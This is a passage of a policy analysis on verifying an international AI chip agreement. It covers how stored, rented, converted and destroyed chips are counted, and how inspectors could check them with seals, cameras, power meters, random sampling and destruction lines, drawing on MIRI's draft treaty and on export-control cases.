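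The rule must also specify who decides t. Inspectors can count crates, but restoration time depends on electricity contracts, repair crews and spare parts, and the owner knows more about these than anyone else. The owner can also shorten t without changing the chips, for instance by building a substation next to the warehouse. And t has to be the average time until the chips return, because they won't all come back on the last day. If A's 600,000 stored chips return steadily over six months, the average is three months, the weight is 0.75, and A's count is 850,000 instead of 700,000, which puts A over the limit.

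Under the formula, a chip with a restoration time longer than H counts as zero, so a country could own five million of them without adding to its count. No measurement would fix this, so a weighted rule would also need an unweighted limit on the total number of chips.

Negotiators could avoid arguing about t at every site by agreeing on fixed weights for a few kinds of storage. The restoration times estimated earlier, with H at 12 months, would give these ranges:

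| Kind of storage | Weight |
|---|---|
| Switched off in place, with power available | 0.94 or more |
| Stockpiled, with a ready site | 0.75 to 0.94 |
| Stockpiled, with a building but no power or cooling | 0 to 0.67 |
| Stockpiled, with no building | 0 |

The third range is too wide to be very useful, and cautious negotiators would have to use its upper end. A simpler version could count every chip in a powered hall as active, whether or not it is on, and every chip in a proper storage site as stored. This is the two-limit rule with a strict definition of storage. It would probably provide most of the benefit of the weights while relying on quantities that inspectors can see. The formula would still help negotiators choose the gap between the two limits. With a gap of 300,000 chips and an average restoration time of three months, the permitted reserve could provide as much computing over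 a year as 225,000 chips running the whole time.

### Parts, empty halls and rented chips

All four rules assume agreement on what counts as a chip and who owns it. An H100 consists of a logic die (the processor itself) and five working stacks of fast memory, joined in one package. A country with 100,000 finished dies and 300,000 memory stacks has no complete chips, but it could assemble 60,000, or 100,000 if it obtained another 200,000 stacks. If only complete chips counted, its total would be zero. If the total included what each country could assemble from its own parts, two friendly governments could avoid the count by keeping the dies in one country and the memory in the other. It would be safer to count each die as a chip from the day the factory finishes it. Inspectors under MIRI's draft would have the figures, because they would monitor production from fabrication onwards, including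 memory, testing and packaging.

Other spare parts, such as circuit boards, fans and power supplies, can't compute, so counting them as chips would make little sense. But they shorten restoration, so inspectors working with weights or storage classes would need to know about them. For example, B may have shredded 400,000 processors but kept the servers that held them, ready for new ones.

Empty data centres with live power connections matter more. MIRI's draft includes cooling and power equipment in its definition of AI hardware, but the 16-chip line depends only on the chips and the links between them. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, A's stored chips need 840 megawatts to run. Suppose that A keeps enough spare power for 200,000 of them and permanently gives up the rest. If those 200,000 could return in three months and the other 400,000 would need new sites that take more than a year, A's weighted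 count with H at 12 months is

400,000 + 200,000 × 0.75 + 400,000 × 0 = 550,000

This is lower than B's, although A hasn't destroyed any chips. A limit on spare powered capacity might therefore do as much as a limit on stored chips. The capacity limit would be harder to write, because a company can clear ordinary servers out of a hall and install AI chips instead. A treaty that counted every hall where this is possible would cover much of the ordinary internet. Counting only halls with the dense power supply and liquid cooling that large AI clusters use would be more manageable, but owners can add both to an ordinary hall within months.

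B has empty halls as well. By destroying 400,000 chips it freed 560 megawatts, and it could fill that space with imports.

A treaty could count chips in other countries toward a party's limit by location, by owner or by user, and the totals can differ widely. If B shreds 400,000 chips at home and then rents 400,000 in a third country, it has 600,000 by location and 1,000,000 by use. A similar problem has already arisen with US export controls. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that companies based in China couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them elsewhere, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers. Since October 2023, US rules had banned exports "for an entity" based in China without stating whether that included a service delivered over the internet. The US government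 now maintains that it always did. Parties to a treaty could disagree over the same phrase.

If every country with a significant number of chips joined, counting chips by location would be enough, since each chip would count against exactly one national limit. MIRI's draft works this way and makes each government answerable for the clusters in its jurisdiction. If only two countries joined, most of the chips either could rent would be in countries outside the treaty. The two could then count the chips they own abroad as well as the chips they rent, and accept that some would count twice. They would also have to identify chips rented through middlemen. According to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the US rule covers customers that train or provide models on behalf of restricted companies. If a data centre won't provide information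 about its customers, then under the rule the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use.

Rented chips are less dependable for cheating than a country's own chips, because the host can cut off access. But the host would first have to notice the cheating and be willing to act, and by then the customer may already have copied a finished model home.

### Old chips, converted chips and new ones

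Companies retire chips all the time, and a government could present this ordinary scrapping as disarmament. It would gain nothing by doing so under a treaty that sets a ceiling, because only the remaining chips count. If the treaty instead requires each country to destroy a set number or percentage of its chips, countries will destroy their oldest ones first, and the cut can be largely fictitious.

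Suppose a country has 800,000 useful chips and 200,000 old ones that it was about to scrap. It keeps the old chips until the baseline declaration, reports 1,000,000, and accepts a 40% cut. It then shreds the 200,000 old chips and 200,000 of the useful ones. Its declared stock falls from 1,000,000 to 600,000, but its useful stock falls by only 25%.

One remedy would be to give less credit for older chips. If chips normally stay in service for six years, a four-year-old chip could earn a third of the credit for a new one, because its owner gives up only two years of use. This would be fairer to a country with a modern fleet. But age doesn't slow a chip down, so the discount would measure the owner's sacrifice rather than the computing power removed. A treaty that sets a ceiling in H100-equivalents avoids this problem and needs no credits for retirement.

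The count needs a rule for chips that leave service without leaving the country. MIRI's draft keeps surplus chips on the register until inspectors certify their destruction. An owner who wanted to sell them instead would have to give at least 14 days' notice and get approval, and the chips would then move from one country's register to another's. The count also has to measure replacements in H100-equivalents, or a country could gain computing power by replacing each old chip with a faster one.

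Converted chips fit the weighting formula if t is the time needed to undo the conversion. MIRI's draft would let its technical body restrict the links between chips, their speed or their numerical precision, so that they could do permitted inference but not banned training. If the restriction consists of missing network cables, t is a few days and the weight is close to 1. If it is a software lock and the owner has the key, t is practically zero. Only an alteration that takes longer than H to reverse would reduce the weight to zero, and then only for training, since the chip can still run finished models. The parties could test a claimed conversion by giving a few hundred altered chips to the other side's engineers and timing the restoration. Until they had done so, they would be wise to count converted chips as active.

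Exemptions by purpose are weaker still, because the chip itself doesn't change. The US rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social networks show their users, because officials don't consider them the same threat to national security. In an arms agreement, an exemption like that would cover any chip whose owner claimed to use it for recommendations.

Production after the baseline date can undo a cut without breaking any promise about the old chips. If B has promised only to destroy 400,000 chips and can buy 50,000 a month, it is back to a million in eight months. Under a total limit of 800,000, it would have to stop after four. The weighted count can include future deliveries, which makes B look less harmless than it did in the table. Over a 12-month warning period, B would receive 600,000 new chips. On average they could work for half the period,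 so their average weight is 0.5. They add 300,000 to B's count and bring it to 900,000, which is over the limit. If each chip takes two months to install, they add about 208,000, and B is still slightly over. By this measure, a country with its own chip factories or a reliable supplier would have to accept a smaller stock than a country without them, which it would probably resist.

The treaty also has to say when a new chip starts to count. If chips counted only once installed, a government could fill warehouses with uncounted new ones. Epoch AI's estimate of chips sold but not yet running suggests the quantities could be large. MIRI's draft would track each chip from the factory until its installation in a declared cluster, and would halt production at any plant where inspectors couldn't do this. It would also let the United States and China, as the treaty's first executive council, cap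 the world's yearly output at a level that allowed for replacing ageing chips and modest growth, but not for stockpiling.

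## How could inspectors check that stored chips stay out of use?

Any rule that treats stored chips differently from running ones needs inspectors who can confirm that each stored chip is present, genuine and without power. This is easier than inspecting a working data centre, where inspectors have to find out what the chips are computing. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. Most of the tools for checking stored chips already exist, although no country is known to have used them on AI chips under a treaty.

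Suppose a country agrees to store one million H100s in 125,000 servers of eight chips each. Inspectors would start with a list of those servers and continue inspecting until the last one leaves storage.

### Declaring and identifying the chips

The owner declares each server's location, its serial number and the serial numbers of its eight chips. Inspectors then visit, count the servers and compare them with the list. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that a register of chip owners and locations would take less than a year to set up. The register would not reveal chips that an owner left off it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that checks on running chips similarly can't rule out work at small secret data centres.

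Checking serial numbers is better for catching mistakes than fraud, because anyone can print a new label, and an owner who controls a chip's firmware may be able to make the chip report a false number.

A cryptographic identity is harder to fake than a label. The manufacturer puts a secret number, called a private key, inside the chip and keeps a public record of the matching public key. An inspector sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with the private key, and the inspector checks the signature against the public key. A chip with a copied label would fail this check because it lacks the private key.

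H100s have such a key, but Scher and Thiergart think it is unclear how well Nvidia has protected it. They assume an opponent with a government's resources and physical possession of the chip. If that opponent extracted the key, it could build a cheap dummy that uses the key to pass the test. Even without extracting the key, it could build a dummy that forwards the inspector's message by radio to the real chip elsewhere. To prevent this forwarding, inspectors would have to run the test in a shielded room with no outside connection.

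The signatures may also become less secure over time. *AI #197*, an issue of an AI newsletter, reports that the US government and eight large technology companies are urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. If a stored chip has an older kind of key built into its hardware, its owner may be unable to upgrade it.

### Testing that the chips are genuine and work

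A government that wanted to cheat could store broken chips and keep using the working ones. Inspectors therefore need to see some of the stored chips run. They could take a server from its crate, connect it to a test bench and run a short benchmark, a standard task with a known amount of work, on each chip.

Inspectors can test whether a stored chip is a real H100 by timing it as it multiplies two square tables of numbers with 32,768 rows each, which takes about 7 × 10^13 operations. An H100 at half its peak speed finishes in about 0.14 seconds. An A100 needs at least 0.23 seconds even at full peak, so a relabelled A100 would be too slow. The inspectors can check the answer on a laptop without repeating the multiplication. They multiply the answer by a random column of numbers, then see whether multiplying that column by the two original tables in turn gives the same result. A few minutes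 of such runs, plus a test that fills the chip's memory and reads it back, would expose most fakes.

A benchmark shows only that the chip worked on the day of the test. The owner could later swap it for a broken one, so inspectors have to seal the server right after the test. Testing also makes the cut easier to reverse, because the owner learns which servers still start and the repair crews get practice.

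Future chips might keep a record of their own use. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes firmware that occasionally saves a snapshot of the AI model in a chip's memory, so that inspectors can later work out what the chip has been training. For a stored chip, any snapshot dated after the chip was sealed would be evidence of cheating. But Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, which owners might not be able to add later.

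### Seals, cameras and meters

A tamper-evident seal is a tag, wire or film that nobody should be able to open and reclose without leaving a mark. Inspectors photograph each seal's unique pattern and check the seal against the photo at the next visit. If 50 servers fit in a shipping container, the million chips fill 2,500 containers, and a team could check every seal on them in a few days.

A skilled team may be able to copy or reopen a seal, and a seal on the door would not reveal a hole in the back wall. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that some seals used under nuclear non-proliferation treaties have reportedly been compromised. It proposes a tamper-evident enclosure for AI chips, which might be ready within one to three years and take 2 to 10 person-years of work. This is difficult partly because staff in a working data centre must be able to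 reach the chips for repairs. Stored chips don't need repairs, so a strong box with good seals may be enough for them.

Inspectors can use cameras to monitor the chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart think international inspectors would probably install their own cameras and point them at the chips to show whether anyone removes, adds or alters any. A camera can have a blind spot or lose power, and an owner might feed it old footage. The owner can also withhold the recordings from inspectors, as Iran did with its centrifuge recordings. A camera that sends a signed image every few minutes is better than one that stores a month of video for collection, because inspectors can notice a missing image the same day.

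Inspectors can also use portal monitoring, in which everything that enters or leaves a fenced site passes through a few gates that both sides watch. Inspectors used it at missile factories under the original START treaty, and Scher and Thiergart expect that it could be in place at data centres within two years.

Electricity meters are particularly useful for chips that stay in their halls. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, a server of eight draws about 11 kilowatts. If a switched-off hall uses a steady 100 kilowatts for lighting and dehumidifiers, turning on even one server raises the reading by about a tenth. But if the hall shares its meter with other halls that draw 100 megawatts, a measurement error of 0.2% could hide 200 kilowatts, enough to run more than 140 H100s. Each dormant hall therefore needs its own meter. Meters can't measure power from a hidden cable or generator,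 but the chips would still give off heat, which infrared cameras might detect.

Working out what a chip is computing from power readings is much harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the unsolved technical problems. Related research, such as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), aims to record all the data that passes between a data centre and the outside world. Such methods matter for the chips that a country keeps running, but in a dormant hall inspectors can unplug the network cable and seal the socket.

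Resident inspectors live near the site and can enter it at any hour. They can investigate a failed camera within minutes, while a visiting team might need a week to arrive. They are expensive because keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees. The host government can also expel them. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight published proposals for AI agreements and found that seven included on-site inspectors and five included tamper-proof cameras.

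### How many chips to check

Testing all million chips at every visit would take too long, so inspectors would test a random sample. Suppose that a share p of the chips is missing, or is a fake that the test would expose. The chance that n random checks all miss the problem is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, that has to be 5% or less:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

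| Share missing | Chips missing out of a million | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 100 | About 30,000 | About 46,000 |

If the stock is large, its size hardly affects how many chips inspectors need to check. They need about 299 checks to detect a 1% loss, whether the stock holds one million chips or ten million. Detecting a smaller percentage loss takes more checks.

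In practice, inspectors would draw whole servers and test all eight chips in each. If the owner has removed 1% of the servers entirely, inspectors still need 299 draws. If the owner has taken one chip from each of many servers, the same loss affects 8% of the servers, and 36 draws are enough. A careful cheat would therefore take whole servers. At half an hour per server, five teams would need about four working days to test 299 servers and more than seven weeks to test 2,995.

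The formula holds only if the sample is random and the owner can't prepare for it. If the owner learns a day early which chips will be checked, it can borrow chips from elsewhere to fill the gaps. Inspectors should draw the sample on arrival, after the owner has committed to its register, and freeze all movement of chips until they finish. The test must also catch every fake. If a fake passes half the time, finding a 1% loss takes 598 checks instead of 299.

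Honest mistakes also produce discrepancies. If 0.1% of the register entries contain a wrong number or rack position, a sample of 2,995 will include about three of these errors. The parties need to agree beforehand how quickly the owner must explain a discrepancy and what happens if it can't.

### When a missing 0.1% matters

Whether inspectors should aim for 1% or 0.1% depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. At 0.1%, a country would have 1,000 hidden H100s, worth about $31 million. Running at 40% of peak, they would take about 40 years to finish the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run from the earlier examples, so inspectors can ignore them if the agreement only prohibits runs of that size.

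MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and the same 1,000 chips could finish a prohibited run in 29 days. That number is also more than 60 times the draft's 16-chip threshold. Better algorithms would make the chips more useful each year. If ten stores each had the same 0.1% loss, a country would have 10,000 hidden chips.

Repeat visits help if inspectors draw a fresh sample each time. If 1,000 chips are missing, one visit with 299 checks has a 26% chance of finding a gap, and ten monthly visits raise the chance to 95%. But a 10^24 FLOP run would finish before the second visit, so an agreement that limits runs to that size needs larger samples or continuous monitoring.

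### Removing chips with notice

Owners will sometimes have good reasons to take chips out of storage, such as to sell or destroy them. They would give notice first, as with stored tanks under the CFE treaty. Inspectors would check the chips' identities at the gate, seal the lorry, and meet it at its destination to update the register. If a chip left without notice, that would be a breach, whatever the owner's explanation.

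A monthly limit on removals would stop an owner from emptying the store through a series of lawful notices. The agreement also has to cover an owner who shuts the inspectors out. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a presumed violation, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a breach.

### The power-off clause in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft would apply some of these methods to chips that are not in storage. Article VII lets declared clusters keep running while international inspectors monitor how their owners use them. If the inspecting body decides its current methods can't give enough assurance about some hardware, the owner must switch it off. Its shutdown must then be continually verified, either by inspectors or by another method the body approves.

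Under this clause, the owner earns nothing from its chips if verification is weak, so a company that wants to keep using them has a reason to accept meters and inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort when other checks leave doubt, because the operator of a consolidated site can cut the power to all its chips from one point.

The clause might also apply very widely at first. David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he isn't an expert, concludes in his overview *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Scher and Thiergart say shutdown is trivial to verify but sacrifices too much for anything except an emergency or a transition, because the same chips could support critical services.

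Article VII covers present use and doesn't require owners to move or dismantle anything, so they could restart these chips as quickly as any others switched off in place.

### Leaving chips in their halls or moving them to a store

The parties could leave the chips where they are or move them to one or a few central storage sites. The restoration times in the table are the estimates given earlier for sites that still have power.

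| | Switched off in place | Moved to a central store |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | No transport, but expensive halls stand idle and inspectors have many sites to cover | Packing, transport and dry storage, but fewer sites, and the halls are free for other work |
| First sign of a restart | A rise on the power meter | Crates at the gate |
| Time until the chips work at scale | A few days to three weeks | Three weeks to three months, or longer if the halls have lost their power |
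| Seizure by the host government | It has to take over many sites, but the chips there are ready to use | It can take everything in one raid, but then has to move and install it |

Inspecting one central store takes fewer people than inspecting many sites. If the million chips were in 50 halls and each hall had two inspectors on duty at all times, the inspectorate would need about 500 people. One store with ten inspectors on duty at all times would need about 50. Scher and Thiergart argue for gathering chips at a few sites, and add that companies could still own them. Only one of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared includes gathering chips in this way.

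More importantly, chips can be stored where there is too little power to run most of them. A warehouse with a one-megawatt connection can power only about 700 H100s, which is more than enough for testing but far too few for a large training run. To use the rest, the owner would have to move them out or build a power supply that would be easy to spot.

Removing the chips also takes time. At 50 servers to a lorry, the stock would fill 2,500 lorries. If they left through a single gate, one every half hour, day and night, removal would take 52 days. A government could speed this up by knocking down a wall, but satellite imagery and resident inspectors would probably reveal it. The first chips could still reach a data hall within a day, so inspectors would not have the full 52 days' warning.

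If all the chips were kept in one store, a single fire, airstrike or act of sabotage could destroy hardware worth $31 billion. A rival might want that vulnerability, since it could respond to a breach by bombing the store before the chips left, but the owner would object for the same reason. A neutral country could hold the chips instead, which would make them harder for the owner to seize, but few governments would accept that unless the other side did the same. Several medium-sized stores, each with a weak power supply, may be a reasonable compromise.

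### Making a restart slower

Seals and cameras reveal a restart but don't delay it. To delay one, the parties could remove parts that the chips need and keep them elsewhere, under the other side's lock or in a third country.

Removing parts from stored servers makes the chips harder to use, but how much harder depends on the part. Power cables and ordinary fans are easy to buy, so removing them achieves little. High-speed network switches and optical links are more specialised, and without them the chips can't train a large model together. But a single eight-chip server can still run many trained models without an outside network. To prevent that, the parties would have to remove the circuit board that connects and powers the chips, which takes more labour and risks damage.

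In the earlier example, a country with 100,000 chips running and 900,000 stored had a breakout time of 23 days if restoration took 10. Suppose that removing the stored chips' network parts raises the restoration time to 120 days. The breakout time is then about 123 days. If the country has secretly kept spare parts for a quarter of the stored chips, though, it can bring back 225,000 of them in 10 days and finish in about 51:

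100,000 × T + 225,000 × (T − 10) = 14.5 million chip-days, so T ≈ 51 days

Inspectors would therefore have to count the spare parts and follow purchases of new ones. Iran's claimed spare tubes for Arak posed the same problem. Even without cheating on spares, the delay grows only about fivefold. Scher and Thiergart want verification and enforcement together to hinder violations far more, for example by making a prohibited run take over 100 times as long.

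Expiring licences could lock the chips themselves. A regulator would issue each chip a signed digital permit for a set period or amount of computing, and the chip would stop when the permit ran out. Stored chips would get no permit. Unlike separate custody, this method leaves no parts to guard. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay from July 2026, describes a version in Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China. Under the plan, data-centre chips would eventually have cryptographic software that lets either country halt their work at any time.

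The lock depends on hardware that its owner cannot tamper with successfully. A government with a million chips could ruin a few thousand looking for a flaw and still have nearly all of them left. If the flaw is in the firmware, the same exploit may unlock every chip of that model at once, whereas missing network parts have to be replaced one at a time. A permit tied to a date also needs a trustworthy clock, which is difficult to provide on a chip without power. A permit for a fixed amount of computing avoids that problem.

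If one government holds the signing key, it can shut down chips that its rival's economy depends on. Baker and colleagues urge caution with any verification tool that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each use. Plan A instead lets either side stop the chips alone, which would be better at stopping violations but would leave more room for abuse.

### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

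Governments worry that whatever proves their compliance will also help rivals spy on them. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the central political problem for some AI agreements.

The owner's confidential data is also easier to protect when chips are in storage. A chip's fast memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Drives in the server may still hold models or customer data, but the owner can remove or wipe them before the inspectors arrive. The benchmark uses only random numbers, so it reveals nothing about the owner's work.

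Inspectors learn how many chips the country has and where they are. They may also see sensitive details, such as the layout of a data hall, the design of a custom chip or the name of a military customer. Moving the chips to a separate storage site removes most of the risk of exposing these details, because foreign inspectors never need to enter the halls where the owner does secret work. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible.

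The host may also suspect the inspectors' equipment, since a camera or meter could contain a hidden transmitter. The inspectors could bring twenty identical cameras and let the host choose ten to take apart and check for hidden parts. The inspectors would then install the other ten, which the host has not touched.

### How ready the methods are in 2026

Publicly known work on verification is still small in scale. In August 2026, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo 2026) described a small group of engineers working on it. The same month, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) urged the US government to speed up such work. The time estimates in the table come from 2024 and are measured from the start of a serious effort.

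| Method | State in late 2026, for stored chips |
|---|---|
| Register and count by serial number | Usable now; Scher and Thiergart estimated less than a year to set up |
| Cryptographic identity | Already in H100s, but with unproven protection against a government |
| Benchmark run | Routine for data-centre operators; no known use under a treaty |
| Seals and cameras | Long in use at nuclear sites; need adapting to racks and crates |
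| Tamper-evident enclosure around the chip | One to five years, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Portal monitoring | Used under START; less than two years for data centres |
| Meter that shows whether a hall is on | Standard equipment |
| Separate custody of parts | Needs no new technology; no known trial at scale |
| Expiring licences | Not ready; Scher and Thiergart thought a version for existing chips might take under two years to design and test, plus time to make and fit it |

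The methods that need the least technology require the most access. If a government admits foreign inspectors to its warehouses, a workable system could be in place within a year or two. Remote checks would have to wait until secure hardware is developed and then replaces or encloses the chips already in use. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. They rate whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as closer to ready. These may work less well at a warehouse with thirty guards than at a data centre with thousands of workers, but emptying the warehouse would take many more people than guarding it, and any of them could report the removal.

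### Detecting a removal and having time to respond

Shavit designs his system for a "covert adversary", a party that breaks the rules only if it can still appear to comply. Sampling, seals and cameras are well suited to catching such a party because it has to steal chips slowly to avoid notice, which gives inspectors many chances to find the theft.

These checks do little against a government willing to break the agreement openly. It can expel the inspectors and start moving the chips the same day. Other governments will know within hours, but what they can do then depends on how long it takes to bring the chips back into use and how much computing the prohibited run needs. They would have about three weeks if the 900,000 stored chips were still installed and ready to run, or about four months if the network parts were held abroad and there were no hidden spares. Better cameras would add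 perhaps a day to either figure.

The time to respond can also shrink while the agreement is in force. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause on frontier AI during which total compute keeps growing, so a country working in secret needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. In his numerical example, cooperation lasts 18.9 months, or 25.5 months if both sides also do matched safety research that each can verify, and 31.8 months with monitoring at half the cost. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but the model gives governments a reason to prefer checks that are cheap to run for years, such as seals on a warehouse with a weak power supply, and to limit the production of new chips while the old ones are in storage.

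## How could inspectors check that chips were destroyed?

Inspectors have to keep checking stored chips for as long as the agreement lasts, but they need to inspect a chip's destruction only once. They can't repeat that inspection later, because a shredded dummy looks much like a shredded H100. The parties therefore have to agree beforehand on which parts must break, and inspectors have to identify each chip before it goes into the shredder.

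### What has to break

In an H100 package, the logic die is about 28 millimetres on each side and each stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is roughly a centimetre across. A thin layer called an interposer connects the die to the stacks through thousands of very short connections. Epoch AI notes that a single die can't be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so newer packages hold more than one. Nvidia's Blackwell has two logic dies and eight memory stacks.

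A chip package can survive the smashing of the circuit board underneath it and be mounted on a new board. Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming cards* describes a factory where workers moved the processor and memory from gaming cards to new boards. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090s get ready to blow with AI-focused makeovers in China* describes a Shenzhen production line doing the same with a newer card. On these cards the memory chips are separate from the processor, so workers have to move both. An H100 has its memory inside the package, so anyone who removes an intact package from a crushed board gets both the processor and its memory.

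A chip's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is worth recovering even when its logic die no longer works. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, say that Chinese companies got around a US ban on HBM by importing it packaged with a cheap logic die and then desoldering it. They suspect that the packager used weak solder to make this easy, so the memory in an H100 would probably be much harder to remove in working order. But the motive to recover it is strong. According to an analysis reported in The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage of high-bandwidth memory*, HBM is China's real weak point in AI chips, and a stockpile of 13 million stacks was enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. A million H100s contain five million working stacks. At eight stacks per new chip, they would supply about 600,000 chips, if the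 stacks survived removal and someone designed a chip to use them.

| Part left intact | What the owner could do with it | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whole package | Mount it on a new board | Shred |
| Logic die | In principle, repackage it with new memory | Shred |
| Memory stacks | Use them in other AI chips, if they survive removal | Shred |
| Board that links a server's eight chips | Plug in replacement chips | Shred |
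| Ordinary processors, memory and network cards | Build other servers, including AI servers | Allow reuse, with a record |
| Power supplies, fans and casing | Save a little money and time | Allow reuse |

A country that keeps 125,000 stripped servers can refill them quickly, but only once new chips arrive. Salvaged dies or memory would shorten the wait for those chips, so a treaty should be strictest about destroying dies and memory. It could require that no piece of a die or memory stack be larger than 5 mm across. A fragment that size can't compute, because the wiring that carries power and signals runs across the whole die.

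Chips that have only stopped working fall far short of this standard, because they may be repairable. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) reports that around a dozen small companies were repairing H100s, A100s and similar chips. One of them repairs up to 500 a month and has a test area with 256 servers, according to The Decoder's *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100*. It charges $1,400 to $2,800 per repair, while an H100 sells for $45,000 or more on the Chinese black market (TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans*). If twelve companies each repaired 500 chips a month, they could repair 100,000 in about 17 months, and a government could shorten that time by training more technicians.

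### Standards written for data

Companies already destroy a lot of computer equipment under published standards, but these standards exist to protect data. The main US guidance is Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its July 2025 draft defines destroying a storage device as making its data unrecoverable even with the best laboratory techniques and leaving the device unable to store data again. The draft's five methods are disintegrating, burning, melting, pulverising and shredding.

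The draft is stricter in one respect than a chip treaty needs to be. It advises against shredding or pulverising for all but the least sensitive data, because storage is now so dense that a small fragment may hold readable information. A fragment of a logic die holds nothing that a treaty needs to protect. The draft also calls cutting a device or shooting a hole through it inadequate for destroying data. A hole through the die would still permanently disable an H100, though the memory stacks might survive.

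The guidance is far too lenient in other respects. An owner can sanitise an encrypted drive by erasing its key, which leaves the hardware working. The draft also advises organisations to concentrate on storage that keeps its contents without power, but an H100's main memory loses them. A certificate of sanitisation therefore doesn't show that a chip can no longer compute. The draft leaves techniques for particular devices to other documents. NIST's announcement of the final September 2025 edition of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* refers users to an engineering standard, IEEE 2883, and to specifications from the US National Security Agency. Treaty negotiators could borrow the draft's record-keeping, including its sample certificate, but would have to write their own standard for physical destruction.

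### A destruction line and its daily load

No known treaty or published proposal describes a verified destruction line for AI chips, but the steps are fairly easy to work out. The owner announces each delivery and lists the serial numbers. Inspectors compare the servers with the register and connect them to a test bench, which checks the chips' identity and runs the same short benchmark used for stored chips. Technicians then remove the chips. Inspectors scan each one as it goes into the hopper and watch the shredder break it.

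After the chips are shredded, inspectors weigh the residue, sieve a sample to look for oversized pieces, and check that the sample contains about the right proportions of silicon and metals. If everything matches, the treaty's technical body removes the chips' serial numbers from the register. The shreds then go to a copper smelter under seal. Smelting is hot enough to melt a chip's wiring, so it would ruin any die that came through the shredder whole.

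Suppose a country has 180 days to destroy a million H100s. The line has to process about 5,600 chips (694 servers) a day, or about 7,800 chips per working day if it closes at weekends. The next table assumes that the line runs every day, that testing a server and dismantling it take half an hour each, and that a chip on its small circuit board weighs 500 grams without its heat sink.

| Step | Daily load | Equipment or staff |
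|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 694 servers | 14 lorries with 50 servers each |
| Identity check and benchmark | 347 hours of testing | 22 test benches, each running 16 hours |
| Removing the chips | 347 hours of work | About 50 technicians |
| Shredding | 2.8 tonnes | One industrial shredder |

Inspectors could therefore test every chip instead of a sample. The 22 benches required would draw about 240 kilowatts, and the Shenzhen repair company has more than ten times as many. Sampling would be cheaper but would miss more fakes. If 0.1% of the servers were fake, inspectors who tested 17 randomly chosen servers a day would have a 5% chance of never picking one over the whole period.

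Shredding whole servers would avoid the work of dismantling them but make the residue much harder to check. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kg, of which the chips and their small boards make up only 4 kg, so the weight of the steel casing would mask a missing chip.

Weighing is a rough check even when only the chips go into the shredder. If 0.5% of the material escapes as dust or sticks to the machinery, the daily loss is 14 kg, the weight of 28 chips. Over 180 days, that margin could conceal the theft of 5,000 chips. Weighing would reveal a missing lorryload, but to detect smaller thefts, inspectors have to scan each chip and watch it until it breaks.

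Destroying 90% of a worldwide stock of 20 million H100-equivalents in 180 days would take 18 lines of this size, or somewhat fewer if much of the stock were newer chips that each count as more than one H100.

### Dummy chips

People may try to fool inspectors with fake hardware. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology To China*, they had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers and then sent large numbers of them on to China. To satisfy auditors, they allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas where the real servers were supposed to be. Before a US Commerce Department inspection, a surveillance camera filmed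 two men allegedly using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them to the replicas.

No court had tested these allegations when the department published them. Supermicro, which isn't a defendant, said the alleged conduct broke its own rules and that it was cooperating with investigators (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*).

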